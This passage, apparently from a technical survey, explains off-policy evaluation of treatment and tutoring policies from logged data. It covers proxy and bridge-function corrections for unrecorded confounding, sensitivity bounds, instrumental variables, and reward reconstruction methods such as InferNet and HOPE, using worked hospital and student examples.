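The log is still usable if it also contains the recommendation. Patients for whom the software recommended the drug survive at a rate of 0.775, and the others at 0.70. Because a coin toss determined the recommendation regardless of severity, these are unbiased estimates of survival if the software recommended the drug to everyone or to no one and clinicians kept overriding as they did. The same applies when a teacher overrides a tutor because a student was ill last week. The evaluator should treat the tutor's suggestion as the action and the teacher's response as part of the environment.

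In other mixed cases, only some of the decisions are confounded. Namkoong and colleagues describe sepsis patients for whom the first decision, whether to give antibiotics on arrival, depends on unrecorded factors. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and so the antibiotics. They assume that a trained team then follows standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. They found that even a small hidden influence can bias the estimate heavily if it affects every decision, because the errors multiply. If it affects only one decision, the possible bias stays small enough for sensitivity methods to give useful bounds. Proxy methods may correct the bias if the log has suitable stand-ins for the missing variable.

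The evaluator can also use this cancellation to avoid the problem by evaluating a narrower change, in which the target policy leaves the first decision to the doctors and changes only the later ones. The first action then has the same probability under both policies, whatever the doctors knew, so its ratio is 1. The evaluator needs weights only for the later steps, where the log contains the inputs.

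### Shifts between semesters and hospitals

A shift in the population can bias an evaluation even when software made every choice. This can happen when an analyst pools periods with different policies. Suppose 100 autumn students average a learning gain of 0.6 and 100 spring students average 0.3, whichever help they get. The tutor showed worked solutions to 80% of the autumn students and 20% of the spring students. In the pooled log, students with worked solutions average 0.54 and the rest average 0.36, a difference due entirely to the semester. Using each semester's own probabilities in the weights gives 0.45 both with and without worked solutions. The semester was a confounder, and the analyst could correct for it because the log recorded it.

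A change between the logged data and future use is harder to handle. The unknown probabilities cancel only when both policies act on the same population, so the estimate describes people like those in the records. If the drug in the hospital example went to a second hospital where 80% of patients are severe, survival with everyone treated would be 0.67 instead of 0.775, even if the first hospital had randomised perfectly. Analysts could not explain the difference from either hospital's database, because neither records severity.

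The meaning of diagnostic labels can also change over time. The definition of sepsis changed in the mid-2010s to emphasise organ dysfunction, so two patients diagnosed with sepsis a few years apart may not have the same condition. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) mentions this change as one of the evolving standards behind intensive-care records.

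Mandel and colleagues expected their players to change over time, since a school holiday in one region alters who is online. They split the six weeks of data into five consecutive periods instead of random groups, and tested each policy on a period they hadn't used to learn it. They also subtracted the random policy's value in each period, so that a week of unusually keen players would not make a policy look good. This test shows how much a policy's advantage varied over the recorded weeks. An evaluator with data from several hospitals could similarly hold out one hospital at a time.

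## Correcting or bounding the bias from unrecorded information

When clinicians or teachers acted on information missing from the log, an evaluator can look for proxies, which are recorded variables related to that information, and use them to recover the target policy's true value. If no suitable proxies exist, the evaluator can still calculate how wrong the estimate might be, given a limit on how strongly the missing information influenced the actions.

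### Two noisy signs of the same hidden state

In the hospital that treated 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones without recording severity, survival with the drug was 0.635 in the log but would be 0.775 if everyone received it. Suppose the log also contains two noisy signs of severity. The ambulance crew rated each patient's risk as high or low, and a nurse drew a blood sample before the treatment decision, though the result came back only afterwards. Each sign is high for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and their errors are unrelated. For 1,000 treated patients, the log then shows:

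| Crew's rating | Patients | Blood test high | Blood test low | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 740 | 580 | 160 | 451 |
| Low | 260 | 160 | 100 | 184 |

An evaluator could treat the two signs as ordinary recorded variables, compare patients with the same readings, and average over the whole ward. That gives 0.69, which is closer to the truth but still biased, because patients with the same readings differ in severity.

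The proxy method looks instead for two numbers, $h_{\text{high}}$ and $h_{\text{low}}$, one for each blood result, that reproduce the survivors in both rows:

$$580\,h_{\text{high}} + 160\,h_{\text{low}} = 451, \qquad 160\,h_{\text{high}} + 100\,h_{\text{low}} = 184$$

The solution is $h_{\text{high}} = 0.483$ and $h_{\text{low}} = 1.067$. The average of $h$ for each kind of patient equals their true survival rate with the drug, although the two values are not survival rates themselves, since one exceeds 1. Severe patients have a high result 80% of the time, so their average is 0.8 × 0.483 + 0.2 × 1.067 = 0.60. The average for mild patients is 0.95. This works because the crew's two groups contain different mixtures of severe and mild patients, so values that fit both groups must also fit each kind of patient separately.

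Half of all patients in the ward, treated or not, have a high blood result, so the value of treating everyone is 0.5 × 0.483 + 0.5 × 1.067 = 0.775. The evaluator found this value without knowing who was severely ill.

The calculation requires conditions on both signs. The crew's rating may influence treatment, but it must otherwise be related to survival and the blood result only through severity. The blood result must not affect the treatment or be affected by it, which is why the example uses a result that arrived too late for the clinicians to see. The rating would violate its condition if crews stopped to stabilise patients they rated as high risk and the delay lowered those patients' survival by 5 percentage points. The true value of treating everyone would then fall to 0.75, but the equations would give 0.81. The equations would still have a solution, so the evaluator would get no warning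 of the error.

### Past and current observations as proxies

A log of many decisions can supply its own proxies if the hidden state persists between steps, because the previous and current observations then reflect related hidden states. Tennenholtz and colleagues used this to prove the first identification result for OPE in a confounded POMDP, meaning a formula that expresses a target policy's value using only quantities the evaluator can estimate from the log.

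Let $O_i$ stand for all possible observations at step $i$. The matrix $P_\beta(O_i \mid a_i, O_{i-1})$ has one row for each possible current observation and one column for each possible previous one, and its entries are frequencies in the log among steps where the action was $a_i$. In the hospital example, its columns are (0.784, 0.216) for a high rating and (0.615, 0.385) for a low one. Solving the two equations amounts to inverting this matrix. For longer trajectories, the theorem gives the probability of each reward under the target policy:

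$$P_{\pi}(r_t) = \sum_{\tau}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_i)\right] P_\beta(r_t, o_t\mid a_t, O_{t-1})\;W_t\,W_{t-1}\cdots W_1$$

$$W_i = P_\beta(O_i\mid a_i,O_{i-1})^{-1}\,P_\beta(O_i,o_{i-1}\mid a_{i-1},O_{i-2}), \qquad W_1 = P_\beta(O_1\mid a_1,O_0)^{-1}P_\beta(O_1)$$

The sum runs over all observable trajectories $\tau$ up to step $t$, and $O_0$ is an observation from before the first decision. Each $W_i$ corrects one step for the hidden state's influence on the action.

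The theorem requires all of these matrices to be invertible. With a binary hidden state and a binary observation, it is enough that the previous observation changes the probability of the current one, whichever action follows. The condition fails if the hidden state is drawn independently at every step, because the past then carries no information about it. The theorem also assumes that the behaviour policy depends only on the hidden state, so a clinician who acts on the recorded blood pressure violates the assumption unless the hidden state includes that reading.

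The size of the matrices is a serious obstacle. Ten yes-or-no measurements give 1,024 possible observations, so each action and step needs a matrix with over a million entries. To reduce this size, Tennenholtz and colleagues proposed the *decoupled POMDP*, which splits the state into an observed part, such as the patient's vital signs, and an unobserved part that generates separate observations. The matrices then need only one row and column for each value of the unobserved part. In their example, the unobserved part is the doctor's mood and impression of the patient, and the observations of it could come from software that rates the sentiment of the doctor's notes.

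In the simulation where confounding had misled importance sampling, the decoupled version's estimate stayed accurate in the typical environment at every level of confounding. In another environment, found by deliberate search, the estimate became noisy under strong confounding because some matrices were nearly impossible to invert. The simulation also used ten million trajectories for a very small problem, in which the observed state, the hidden state and its trace could each take only four values.

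The original theorem also requires the number of possible observations to equal the number of hidden states, which is unrealistic when a chart has thousands of possible readings and the illness has a few forms. Nair and Jiang (2021), in *A Spectral Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation for POMDPs*, replaced invertibility with the weaker condition that the rank of each matrix equals the number of hidden states. They also used the whole recorded past as a proxy, not just the previous observation, which can only make the condition easier to meet. They needed extra assumptions to extend the other proxy further into the future, because anything recorded after an action may be an effect of that action.

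### Bridge functions

Matrices don't work for continuous measurements such as blood pressure. The numbers $h_{\text{high}}$ and $h_{\text{low}}$ generalise to a *bridge function*, a function of a proxy whose average, for each hidden state, equals the quantity the evaluator would calculate if the state were visible. Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, define two of them. For a single decision with hidden state $s$, earlier observation $o_0$ and current observation $o_1$, the value bridge $b_V$ and the weight bridge $b_W$ satisfy

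$$\mathbb{E}[b_V(a, o_1)\mid s, a] = \mathbb{E}[r\,\pi(a\mid o_1)\mid s, a], \qquad \mathbb{E}[b_W(a, o_0)\mid s, a] = \frac{1}{\beta(a\mid s)}$$

and either one gives the target policy's value:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a b_V(a,o_1)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[b_W(a,o_0)\,r\,\pi(a\mid o_1)\big]$$

The evaluator can't solve the two defining equations directly, because they contain $s$. Shi and colleagues proved that, if true bridge functions exist, it is enough to solve the equations with $s$ replaced by $o_0$ in the first and by $o_1$ in the second. Several functions may solve these equations, and any of them will do.

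In the hospital example, the value bridge for treating everyone is $h$. The weight bridge gives treated patients a weight of −1.85 if the crew rated them high and 12.96 if it rated them low. Although one weight is negative, the average weight in each severity group is the correct importance weight. For severe patients it is 0.8 × (−1.85) + 0.2 × 12.96 = 1.11, which is 1/0.9, and for mild patients it is 10, which is 1/0.1. Adding up the weights of the treated survivors and dividing by all 2,000 patients, treated and untreated, again gives (−1.85 × 451 + 12.96 × 184) / 2,000 = 0.775.

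The correction greatly reduces precision. By the usual formula, these weights have an effective sample size of about 87 patients, compared with 1,000 for the biased estimate that gives every treated patient a weight of 2. Chance alone would make the number of survivors in the low-rated group vary by about seven. Six more survivors there would raise the estimate from 0.775 to 0.814, but would raise the plain average among treated patients by only 0.006. With weaker proxies, where each sign is high for 60% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones, the same six survivors would raise the estimate to 0.858. The method is still correct on average with weak proxies, but it is too imprecise to be of much use in a small log.

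Shi and colleagues tested their estimator on a simulated problem with a binary hidden state. The log contained 10,000 trajectories of 100 steps, and the behaviour policy picked the action that matched the hidden state with a fixed probability. The naive estimator treated the observation as if it were the state:

| Probability that the action matched the hidden state | True value | Bridge estimate | Naive estimate |
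|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.94 | 5.01 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 (no confounding) | 4.99 | 5.01 | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | 5.03 | 5.07 | 3.01 |

For a sequence of decisions, Miao, Qi and Zhang (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models*, solve for bridge functions backwards from the last step, much as FQE works backwards through the rewards. Let $o_t$ be the recorded state, which the clinician may use, $z_t$ the proxy related to the action, and $w_t$ the proxy related to the reward. Starting from $v_{T+1} = 0$, each step solves

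$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_t(w_t,o_t,a_t) - r_t - v_{t+1}(w_{t+1},o_{t+1}) \;\big|\; z_t,o_t,a_t\big] = 0, \qquad v_t(w,o) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\,q_t(w,o,a)$$

and the policy's value is the average of $v_1(w_1, o_1)$. The recorded history before step $t$ can serve as $z_t$. FQE would fit $q_t$ by ordinary regression on the variables it takes as inputs. Here $q_t$ depends on $w_t$ while the condition holds on average given $z_t$, so the evaluator has to work backwards from averages to the function that produced them. Very different functions can have nearly the same averages, a difficulty known as ill-posedness. The 60/40 signs in the hospital are a mild example.

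Miao and colleagues proved an error bound that grows as $T^{7/2}$ in the number of steps $T$, compared with $T^3$ for standard OPE without hidden variables. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by about 11 instead of 8. The $T^{7/2}$ rate holds only if the errors passed from step to step stay under control. The bound shrinks much more slowly with sample size if the equations are badly ill-posed. Miao and colleagues tested the method in simulation.

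*Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the bridge functions in two stages with cross-fitting, which uses different parts of the log for the different stages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a doubly robust estimator by Andrew Bennett and Nathan Kallus that combines both kinds of bridge function. They demonstrated it in a sepsis simulator where the doctor sees whether a patient has diabetes but the log records it only partly.

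### Future-dependent value functions

Proxies can also help when the actions depended only on recorded information, so that importance sampling is unbiased but its weights grow too quickly to be useful. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2023), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, look for a function $g$ of the next few observations and actions, $f_t$, whose average for each hidden state is the target policy's value from that state:

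$$\mathbb{E}[g(f_t)\mid s_t] = V^\pi(s_t)$$

The average is over futures that occurred under the old policy. The evaluator can't see $s_t$, so a stretch of earlier observations and actions $e_t$ takes its place, and $g$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a_t\mid o_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid o_t)}\big\{r_t + \gamma\, g(f_{t+1})\big\} - g(f_t)\;\middle|\; e_t\right] = 0$$

The equation contains one action ratio instead of a product of ratios over the whole trajectory. It works if later data contain enough information about the hidden state for $g$ to exist, earlier data contain enough to determine it, and the old policy reached the hidden states that the new one would reach.

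The behaviour probability in the equation depends only on the current observation, so the method doesn't correct for a clinician's private knowledge. Uehara and colleagues point out that the earlier bridge methods don't cover their setting, because those methods assume a behaviour policy that depends only on the hidden state. An evaluator has to know how the actions were chosen before deciding between these methods.

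Uehara and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulation in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, after adding noise to the four recorded measurements. Each log had 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps. The method used the last three steps as the past and one observation as the future. Over 100 repetitions, it had lower mean squared error than importance sampling and a method that ignored the noise.

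A longer future reveals more about the hidden state, but it also means estimating many more values of $g$. With ten possible observations and three actions, there are 10 possible futures of one observation, 300 of two and 9,000 of three. In 2024, Zhang and Jiang found another problem with Uehara and colleagues' error bound, which depends on how large $g$ can get. The natural way to construct $g$ multiplies future rewards by all the future importance weights, which brings back the exponential growth the method was meant to avoid.

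They then showed that the error bound grows only polynomially with the number of steps if two coverage conditions hold. *Outcome coverage* roughly requires that futures under the old policy distinguish the hidden states well enough to recover the new policy's value from each one. *Belief coverage* requires that the logged histories suggest a wide enough range of hidden states to reproduce the mix that the new policy would produce.

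These guarantees apply to target policies that use only the current observation. For target policies that use the whole history, Zhang and Jiang (2025) analysed fitting a POMDP model, which has a guarantee if the current observation alone is informative about the hidden state or if the policy that collected the data ignored history. They left open the case where both policies use history and it takes several future observations to reveal the state, and conjectured that this case is intractable.

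### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is something that changes which action people receive, has no other effect on the outcome, and is unrelated to the hidden state. A drug shortage unrelated to patients' health could be one, and so could a software recommendation that depends on a coin toss, if clinicians sometimes override it.

In the hospital where clinicians override half of the "no drug" recommendations for severe patients, survival is 0.775 when the software recommends the drug and 0.70 when it doesn't. All patients in the first group receive the drug, as do a quarter of those in the second. The standard calculation divides the difference in survival by the difference in treatment:

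$$\frac{0.775 - 0.70}{1 - 0.25} = 0.10$$

The drug's average benefit over all patients is 0.125. The instrumental-variable estimate is smaller because it measures the benefit only for patients whose treatment depended on the coin toss, a group that includes all the mild patients but only half of the severe ones. A policy that treats everyone also affects the other severe patients, and the coin toss gives no information about the drug's benefit for them.

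Evaluating a sequence of decisions normally requires an instrument that keeps affecting the actions throughout the sequence. A drug shortage on the morning of admission, for example, has little bearing on the dose on day three. Miao and colleagues place the existing instrumental-variable methods for OPE among those that assume hidden factors are independent from step to step, which doesn't fit a lasting illness. Logged data can be used to check whether an instrument changes treatment, but not whether it affects outcomes other than through treatment.

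### Bounding the bias for one decision

Without proxies or an instrument, the evaluator can ask how wrong the estimate would be if hidden factors had influenced the actions by no more than a certain amount. Bruns-Smith uses a limit $\Gamma \geq 1$ on the odds of treatment. For a recorded situation $o$, a hidden factor $u$ and an action $a$, it requires

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\beta(a\mid o,u)\,/\,\big(1-\beta(a\mid o,u)\big)}{\beta(a\mid o)\,/\,\big(1-\beta(a\mid o)\big)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

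where $\beta(a\mid o)$ is the average probability that the evaluator can estimate from the log. With $\Gamma = 1$, hidden factors have no influence. With $\Gamma = 2$ and an average probability of 0.5, every patient's own probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

The evaluator doesn't know the factor $w = \beta(a\mid o)/\beta(a\mid o,u)$ that would correct each treated patient's outcome, but writing $p$ for $\beta(a\mid o)$ and rearranging the limit gives

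$$\ell \le w \le k, \qquad \ell = p + \frac{1-p}{\Gamma}, \qquad k = p + \Gamma(1-p)$$

The factors must also average 1 among treated patients. The lowest possible value comes from giving the patients who died as much weight as these rules allow, and the highest from giving them as little as possible. If a share $m$ of the treated patients survived, the value lies between

$$\max\{m\,\ell,\; 1-(1-m)\,k\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{m\,k,\; 1-(1-m)\,\ell\}$$

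With $p = 0.5$ and $\Gamma = 2$, the limits on $w$ are 0.75 and 1.5. The hospital log then gives these intervals for survival:

| Limit $\Gamma$ | Drug for everyone | Drug for no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.476 to 0.726 | 0.775 to 0.888 |
| 3 | 0.423 to 0.757 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.353 to 0.797 | 0.472 to 0.917 |

The true values are 0.775 and 0.65, and the intervals contain both only at the bottom of the table. The true limit $\Gamma$ is 9, because the odds of treatment were 9 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 1 on average. An evaluator who assumed a limit of 2 would wrongly conclude that withholding the drug is safer. The intervals first overlap when $\Gamma$ reaches about 2.4, so the log supports that conclusion only if unrecorded factors changed the odds of treatment by less than that.

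Researchers measure the limit differently. Bruns-Smith writes that Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds between any two values of the hidden factor instead of comparing each value with the average, and that their limit grows roughly as the square of the limit based on the average. In the hospital example, their limit would be 81 instead of 9.

### Why the bounds widen over many decisions

Suppose that 97% of patients survive each of ten steps under treatment, and that every step has $p = 0.5$ and $\Gamma = 2$. If the hidden factors are independent from step to step, survival at each step could be as low as 95.5% or as high as 97.75%. Over all ten steps, it could be from 63% to 80%, so the interval widens from about 2 points to 17.

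If the hidden factor lasts, as an undiagnosed illness does, the evaluator can't treat the steps separately. The factors $w$ multiply along the whole trajectory, so over ten steps their product ranges from $0.75^{10} = 0.06$ to $1.5^{10} = 58$. Applying the one-decision formula to a ten-step survival rate of 74% with this range gives an interval from 4% to 98.5%. A more careful analysis may narrow this crude bound, but it shows how quickly a modest limit stops being informative. Even with $\Gamma = 1.1$, the product would range from 0.63 to 1.63.

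Two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether such bounds are useful. Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou calculated reasonably narrow bounds for processes that run indefinitely, while Namkoong and colleagues obtained useful bounds only when a single decision was confounded. Bruns-Smith traced the disagreement to an assumption that only Kallus and Zhou make, that hidden factors are independent across steps.

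Under the independence assumption, Bruns-Smith adapts FQE so that each round uses the lowest average the limits allow instead of the ordinary regression average. A second version models how situations follow each other and adds a limit $\Delta$ on how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of each next situation. Experts may be able to set $\Delta$ from what they know about an illness, and a smaller $\Delta$ narrows the bounds.

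Bruns-Smith compared the second version with Namkoong and colleagues' method on four small simulated problems in which only the first decision was confounded. The table shows the lower bounds on the target policy's value, using the true size of the confounding for each method:

| Problem | Estimate ignoring confounding | Lower bound, independent hidden factors | Lower bound, Namkoong and colleagues |
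|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state example | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Small graph | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Car on a hill | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |
| Grid | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

In the car problem, the old policy is worth about −18.2, so the bound of −16.0 shows that the new policy is better, but the bound of −64.5 does not. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Namkoong and colleagues because the two methods used different limits. When Bruns-Smith used the same numerical limit for both, the bounds from Namkoong and colleagues improved on the first two problems but remained unusable on the other two.

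Even a tight bound doesn't apply to a patient whose chronic illness is missing from the chart if it assumes that hidden factors are independent over time. Kallus and Zhou's bounds have the same restriction. They were also much looser over long horizons in Bruns-Smith's tests, though they apply to the long-run average reward rather than the total. Bruns-Smith and Zhou later developed a version of worst-case FQE for larger problems, which also assumes that hidden factors don't persist, and applied it to simulations and sepsis records. The policy's true value is unknown for the sepsis records, so that application can't show whether the bounds contain it.

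A lasting hidden state helps proxy methods because many observations carry information about it. But it also makes the bounds wide, because one unrecorded cause can push every decision in the same direction.

### What an evaluator can check

An evaluator using proxies can check whether they are related to each other among people who received the same action. If they aren't, the equations that rely on them have no stable solution. Resampling the log shows how much the estimate varies, and very large or negative weights are a sign of weak proxies. The rank of the observation matrix shows the smallest number of hidden states that could have produced the log.

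No calculation on the log can show that the proxies capture every hidden difference that matters. Suppose some severe patients are also frail, clinicians notice this and treat them less often, and frailty affects neither the crew's rating nor the blood test. The proxy equations would still have a solution, but it would be wrong. Shi and colleagues make the related point that solving the observable equations isn't enough if the true bridge functions don't exist.

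*Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that existing methods generally assume the analyst knows which variables are valid proxies, and proposes an algorithm that learns them from the recorded variables. This removes some of the guesswork in choosing proxies, but the recorded variables must still include valid ones.

$\Gamma$ also can't be estimated from the log, because the hospital data look the same whether the true limit is 1 or 9. An evaluator can calculate the value at which a conclusion fails, such as 2.4, and ask clinicians whether anything unrecorded that they see at the bedside could change the odds of treatment by that factor. One evaluation on a stroke registry reports the E-value, a similar threshold expressed as a risk ratio.

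Analysts can also judge whether a limit is plausible by hiding a recorded variable, such as blood pressure, and measuring how far the odds of treatment shift when it is put back. If a routine measurement shifts the odds threefold, a limit of 2 for everything unrecorded is hard to defend. This comparison is only a rough guide, because an unrecorded factor may be stronger than any recorded one.

Where a log has plausible proxies, the evaluator can compare the two approaches. In the hospital, the proxy estimate of 0.775 lies inside the interval for treating everyone only if $\Gamma$ is at least 4.3. Accepting that estimate therefore means accepting that unrecorded information changed some patients' odds of treatment more than fourfold. The ward's clinicians can judge whether that is plausible.

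## Evaluating policies when only a final outcome is observed

When a log records only one outcome per person, an evaluator can treat that outcome as the reward for the last step or try to estimate how much each step contributed to it.

### Putting the outcome on the last step

In the four-student log, students A and B received action 1 twice and scored 0.9 and 0.7. C received action 1 and then action 0 and scored 0.4, and D received action 0 twice and scored 0.2. Weighted importance sampling uses one weight for the whole trajectory, so it makes no difference how the evaluator divides the scores between the two decisions. For per-decision importance sampling, the division matters:

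| Where the log records the score | Weighted, whole trajectory | Per-decision |
|---|---|---|
| All on the second decision | 0.741 | 1.096 |
| Half on each | 0.741 | 0.958 |
| All on the first decision | 0.741 | 0.82 |

The last entry is (1.6 × 0.9 + 1.6 × 0.7 + 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2) / 4. This calculation leaves out the ratio for the second decision, so in a large log it would give the value of following the target policy once and then going back to the tutor's coin toss. That differs from the value of the target policy, even though the entry looks more sensible than 1.096. If scores follow the equation that fitted these students earlier (0.2 + 0.2 × first action + 0.4 × second action), the first value is 0.56 and the target policy's value is 0.68.

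*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that plain importance sampling and per-decision weighting both give the right value on average under the usual assumptions. Per-decision weighting also requires that later actions not affect earlier rewards. A final score meets this condition only when it is treated as the reward for the last step, where per-decision weighting is the same as plain importance sampling. The two methods therefore had identical errors in the tutor study by Gao and colleagues.

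### Why totals do not reveal the step rewards

Knowing the true step rewards would help, because an evaluator could then leave the later weights out when estimating early rewards. For a tutoring policy that gives its preferred option probability 0.6, the effective sample size is 81 students over ten problems but about 570 over the first three, so the evaluator could estimate the learning from those three problems much more precisely.

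The totals don't determine the step rewards, though. The tutor's log has 1,307 learning gains and 13,070 decisions, which makes 1,307 equations with ten times as many unknowns. Assuming that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward reduces the number of unknowns, but some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much remains when the states are fully visible and the exact total is known for every trajectory that could occur. Rewards in situations that nobody can reach could be anything. The other rewards are fixed only up to *potential shaping*, which attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with zero for starting and final states, and changes every reward to

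$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The $\Phi(s')$ added to the reward at one step is subtracted at the next, so every trajectory's total reward stays the same. For example, a student may grasp a principle on problem four and use it on problem nine. One set of rewards credits problem four and another credits problem nine, and no collection of post-test scores can distinguish the two.

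This ambiguity doesn't affect the value of a policy, because two sets of rewards that always give the same total also give the same average total. But a teacher can't use the rebuilt rewards to tell which problem taught the most.

### Fitting step rewards to the total

The usual way to rebuild step rewards is a regression. A model $f$ with parameters $\theta$ takes the observation and action at each step and returns a reward, and the fit makes these rewards add up to the recorded outcome $G_i$ as closely as possible:

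$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(G_i - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} f(o_{i,t},a_{i,t};\theta)\right)^2$$

If the observation for the four students is just the problem number and there is no discounting, the best fit gives a reward of 0.2 for action 1 on the first problem and 0.4 for action 1 on the second. It also gives a constant of 0.2, which can be added to the reward on either problem. The rebuilt totals are 0.8 for A and B, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for D. With these rewards, the weighted per-decision estimate is 0.731 wherever the constant is added. This is slightly closer to the 0.68 implied by the equation than 0.741 is, because the first reward is no longer multiplied by the weight for the second action.

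Here each rebuilt reward depends only on what had happened by its own step, so, unlike the raw score, it can safely be assigned to the first step. The same regression can use a patient's rating of a whole treatment as the total.

Other methods divide the total differently. *IRCR* (2020) shares it equally, so a gain of 0.4 over ten problems becomes 0.04 for each. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) fits the total with a random subset of the steps, which places it between equal sharing and the regression. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes this method as a compromise between the complexity of the division and its accuracy. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, fit a probability distribution for each step's reward instead of a single number.

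*RUDDER* (2018), an early method of this kind, distinguishes between spreading a person's actual outcome over the steps and spreading the expected outcome for someone with the same recorded sequence. The expected outcome leaves out luck on the day of the test. The regression spreads something close to the expected outcome, unless the model is flexible enough to reproduce every student's score exactly.

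The regression assumes that the outcome is a sum of terms, that each term depends only on the current observation and action, and that the model can represent those terms. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analysed policy learning under these assumptions with fully observed states. They found that the number of trajectories needed to learn a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps. This is a factor of $H$ more than when a reward is recorded at every step, and they proved that no method can avoid the extra factor.

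Learning can require far more data if the outcome isn't a sum. Ren and Xie also studied outcomes that count as a success only if every step succeeds, and showed that the number of trajectories needed can then grow as $2^H$, which is about a thousand for ten steps and a million for twenty, before constants. Survival is more like this case than like a test score, since a patient who gets through 19 of 20 four-hour steps and dies in the last has not achieved 95% of the outcome. An additive model of survival may still be a useful approximation, but the evaluator needs to check its predictions.

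### Earlier versions: Gaussian processes and InferNet

HOPE grew out of two earlier methods from the same research group at North Carolina State University, both designed for learning policies. Azizsoltani, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent*, treated the unknown rewards as random quantities with a prior distribution, known as a Gaussian process. If $r$ is the list of all step rewards, with prior mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, and $D$ is the matrix that adds up each person's discounted rewards, the outcomes are $R = Dr + \text{noise}$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The estimated rewards are then

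$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid R] = \mu + C D^{\top}\left(D C D^{\top} + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}(R - D\mu)$$

The formula spreads the difference between each outcome and the outcome expected under the prior over the steps. With one student, no noise or discounting, and a prior that treats all ten problems alike, a gain of 0.4 becomes 0.04 per problem, as in equal sharing. This division comes entirely from the prior, and outcomes from other students change it only if $C$ links similar steps across students.

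Azizsoltani and colleagues checked the result in GridWorld, a small game on a grid of squares where the true rewards are known. The typical error stopped falling after about 100 trajectories, at 0.14 for one kind of reward and 0.08 for another. They explain that some squares offered only one action, so there was too little evidence in the data to divide the total there.

In a classroom, the rebuilt rewards made no clear difference. The researchers used 786 logs from a logic tutor to learn one policy from the delayed rewards and another from the rebuilt ones. In 2018 they compared each with random teaching, the first in spring and the second in autumn. Neither did significantly better than random overall, although both had looked reasonable by expected cumulative reward. When the researchers split the autumn groups by ability, students who started out stronger scored higher under the rebuilt-reward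 policy than under random teaching (20 students against 22, p = 0.024). No trial compared the two learned policies directly.

The calculation also becomes slow in large logs, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of trajectories. *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks* (Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with the regression, using the same neural network at every step. In GridWorld, InferNet's error against the true rewards was 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the Gaussian process. When random noise was added to the rewards, the errors rose to 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. Only nine of the 98 squares held a reward of +1 or −1, so if visits were spread evenly, guessing zero everywhere would give an error of about 0.3, lower than the Gaussian process's error with noisy rewards.

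In the same game, a learner that saw the true reward at every step found the best policy from 10 recorded games. Learning from either kind of rebuilt reward took about 150 games, and learning from the total alone gave poor results. This was a favourable test because the recorded state was complete and the rewards did add up to the total.

### How HOPE works

HOPE (human-centric off-policy evaluation) estimates a policy's value from reconstructed rewards. Gao and colleagues first use InferNet's regression to give every step a preliminary reward $\tilde r_t$. They expect these rewards to be unreliable because the observation leaves out part of the person's state, so they adjust them at moments that seem to matter most.

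To find those moments, they train a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. A situation $o$ counts as a *critical observation* if the choice of action there makes a large difference to the estimated future reward:

$$\max_{a',a''}\big(Q(o,a') - Q(o,a'')\big) > h$$

They set the threshold $h$ where the curve of these differences bends, which gave 1.1 for the tutor. The learning gain can't exceed 1, and live averages were below 0.2, so differences above 1.1 suggest that the network overestimated the values or used a different scale. The threshold may still separate situations sensibly, but the differences aren't credible estimates of learning.

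For each critical observation, HOPE finds similar people. It groups observations into clusters and records the share of time each person spent in each cluster and the share of each action. The distance between two people is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for observations and one for actions. This divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. For example, if a student solved five problems alone, studied three and worked with the tutor on two, the action part of the distance is 0.03 for a student with a 4–4–2 split and 0.55 for one with a 1–8–1 split.

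Gao and colleagues keep the five nearest people. From each, they take the single moment whose observation is closest to the critical one, and the average preliminary reward at these five moments, $\bar r_t$, replaces $\tilde r_t$. Other steps keep their preliminary rewards. With $\hat r_{i,t}$ for the final reward of person $i$ at step $t$, the estimate is ordinary weighted importance sampling:

$$\hat V_{\text{HOPE}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\hat r_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

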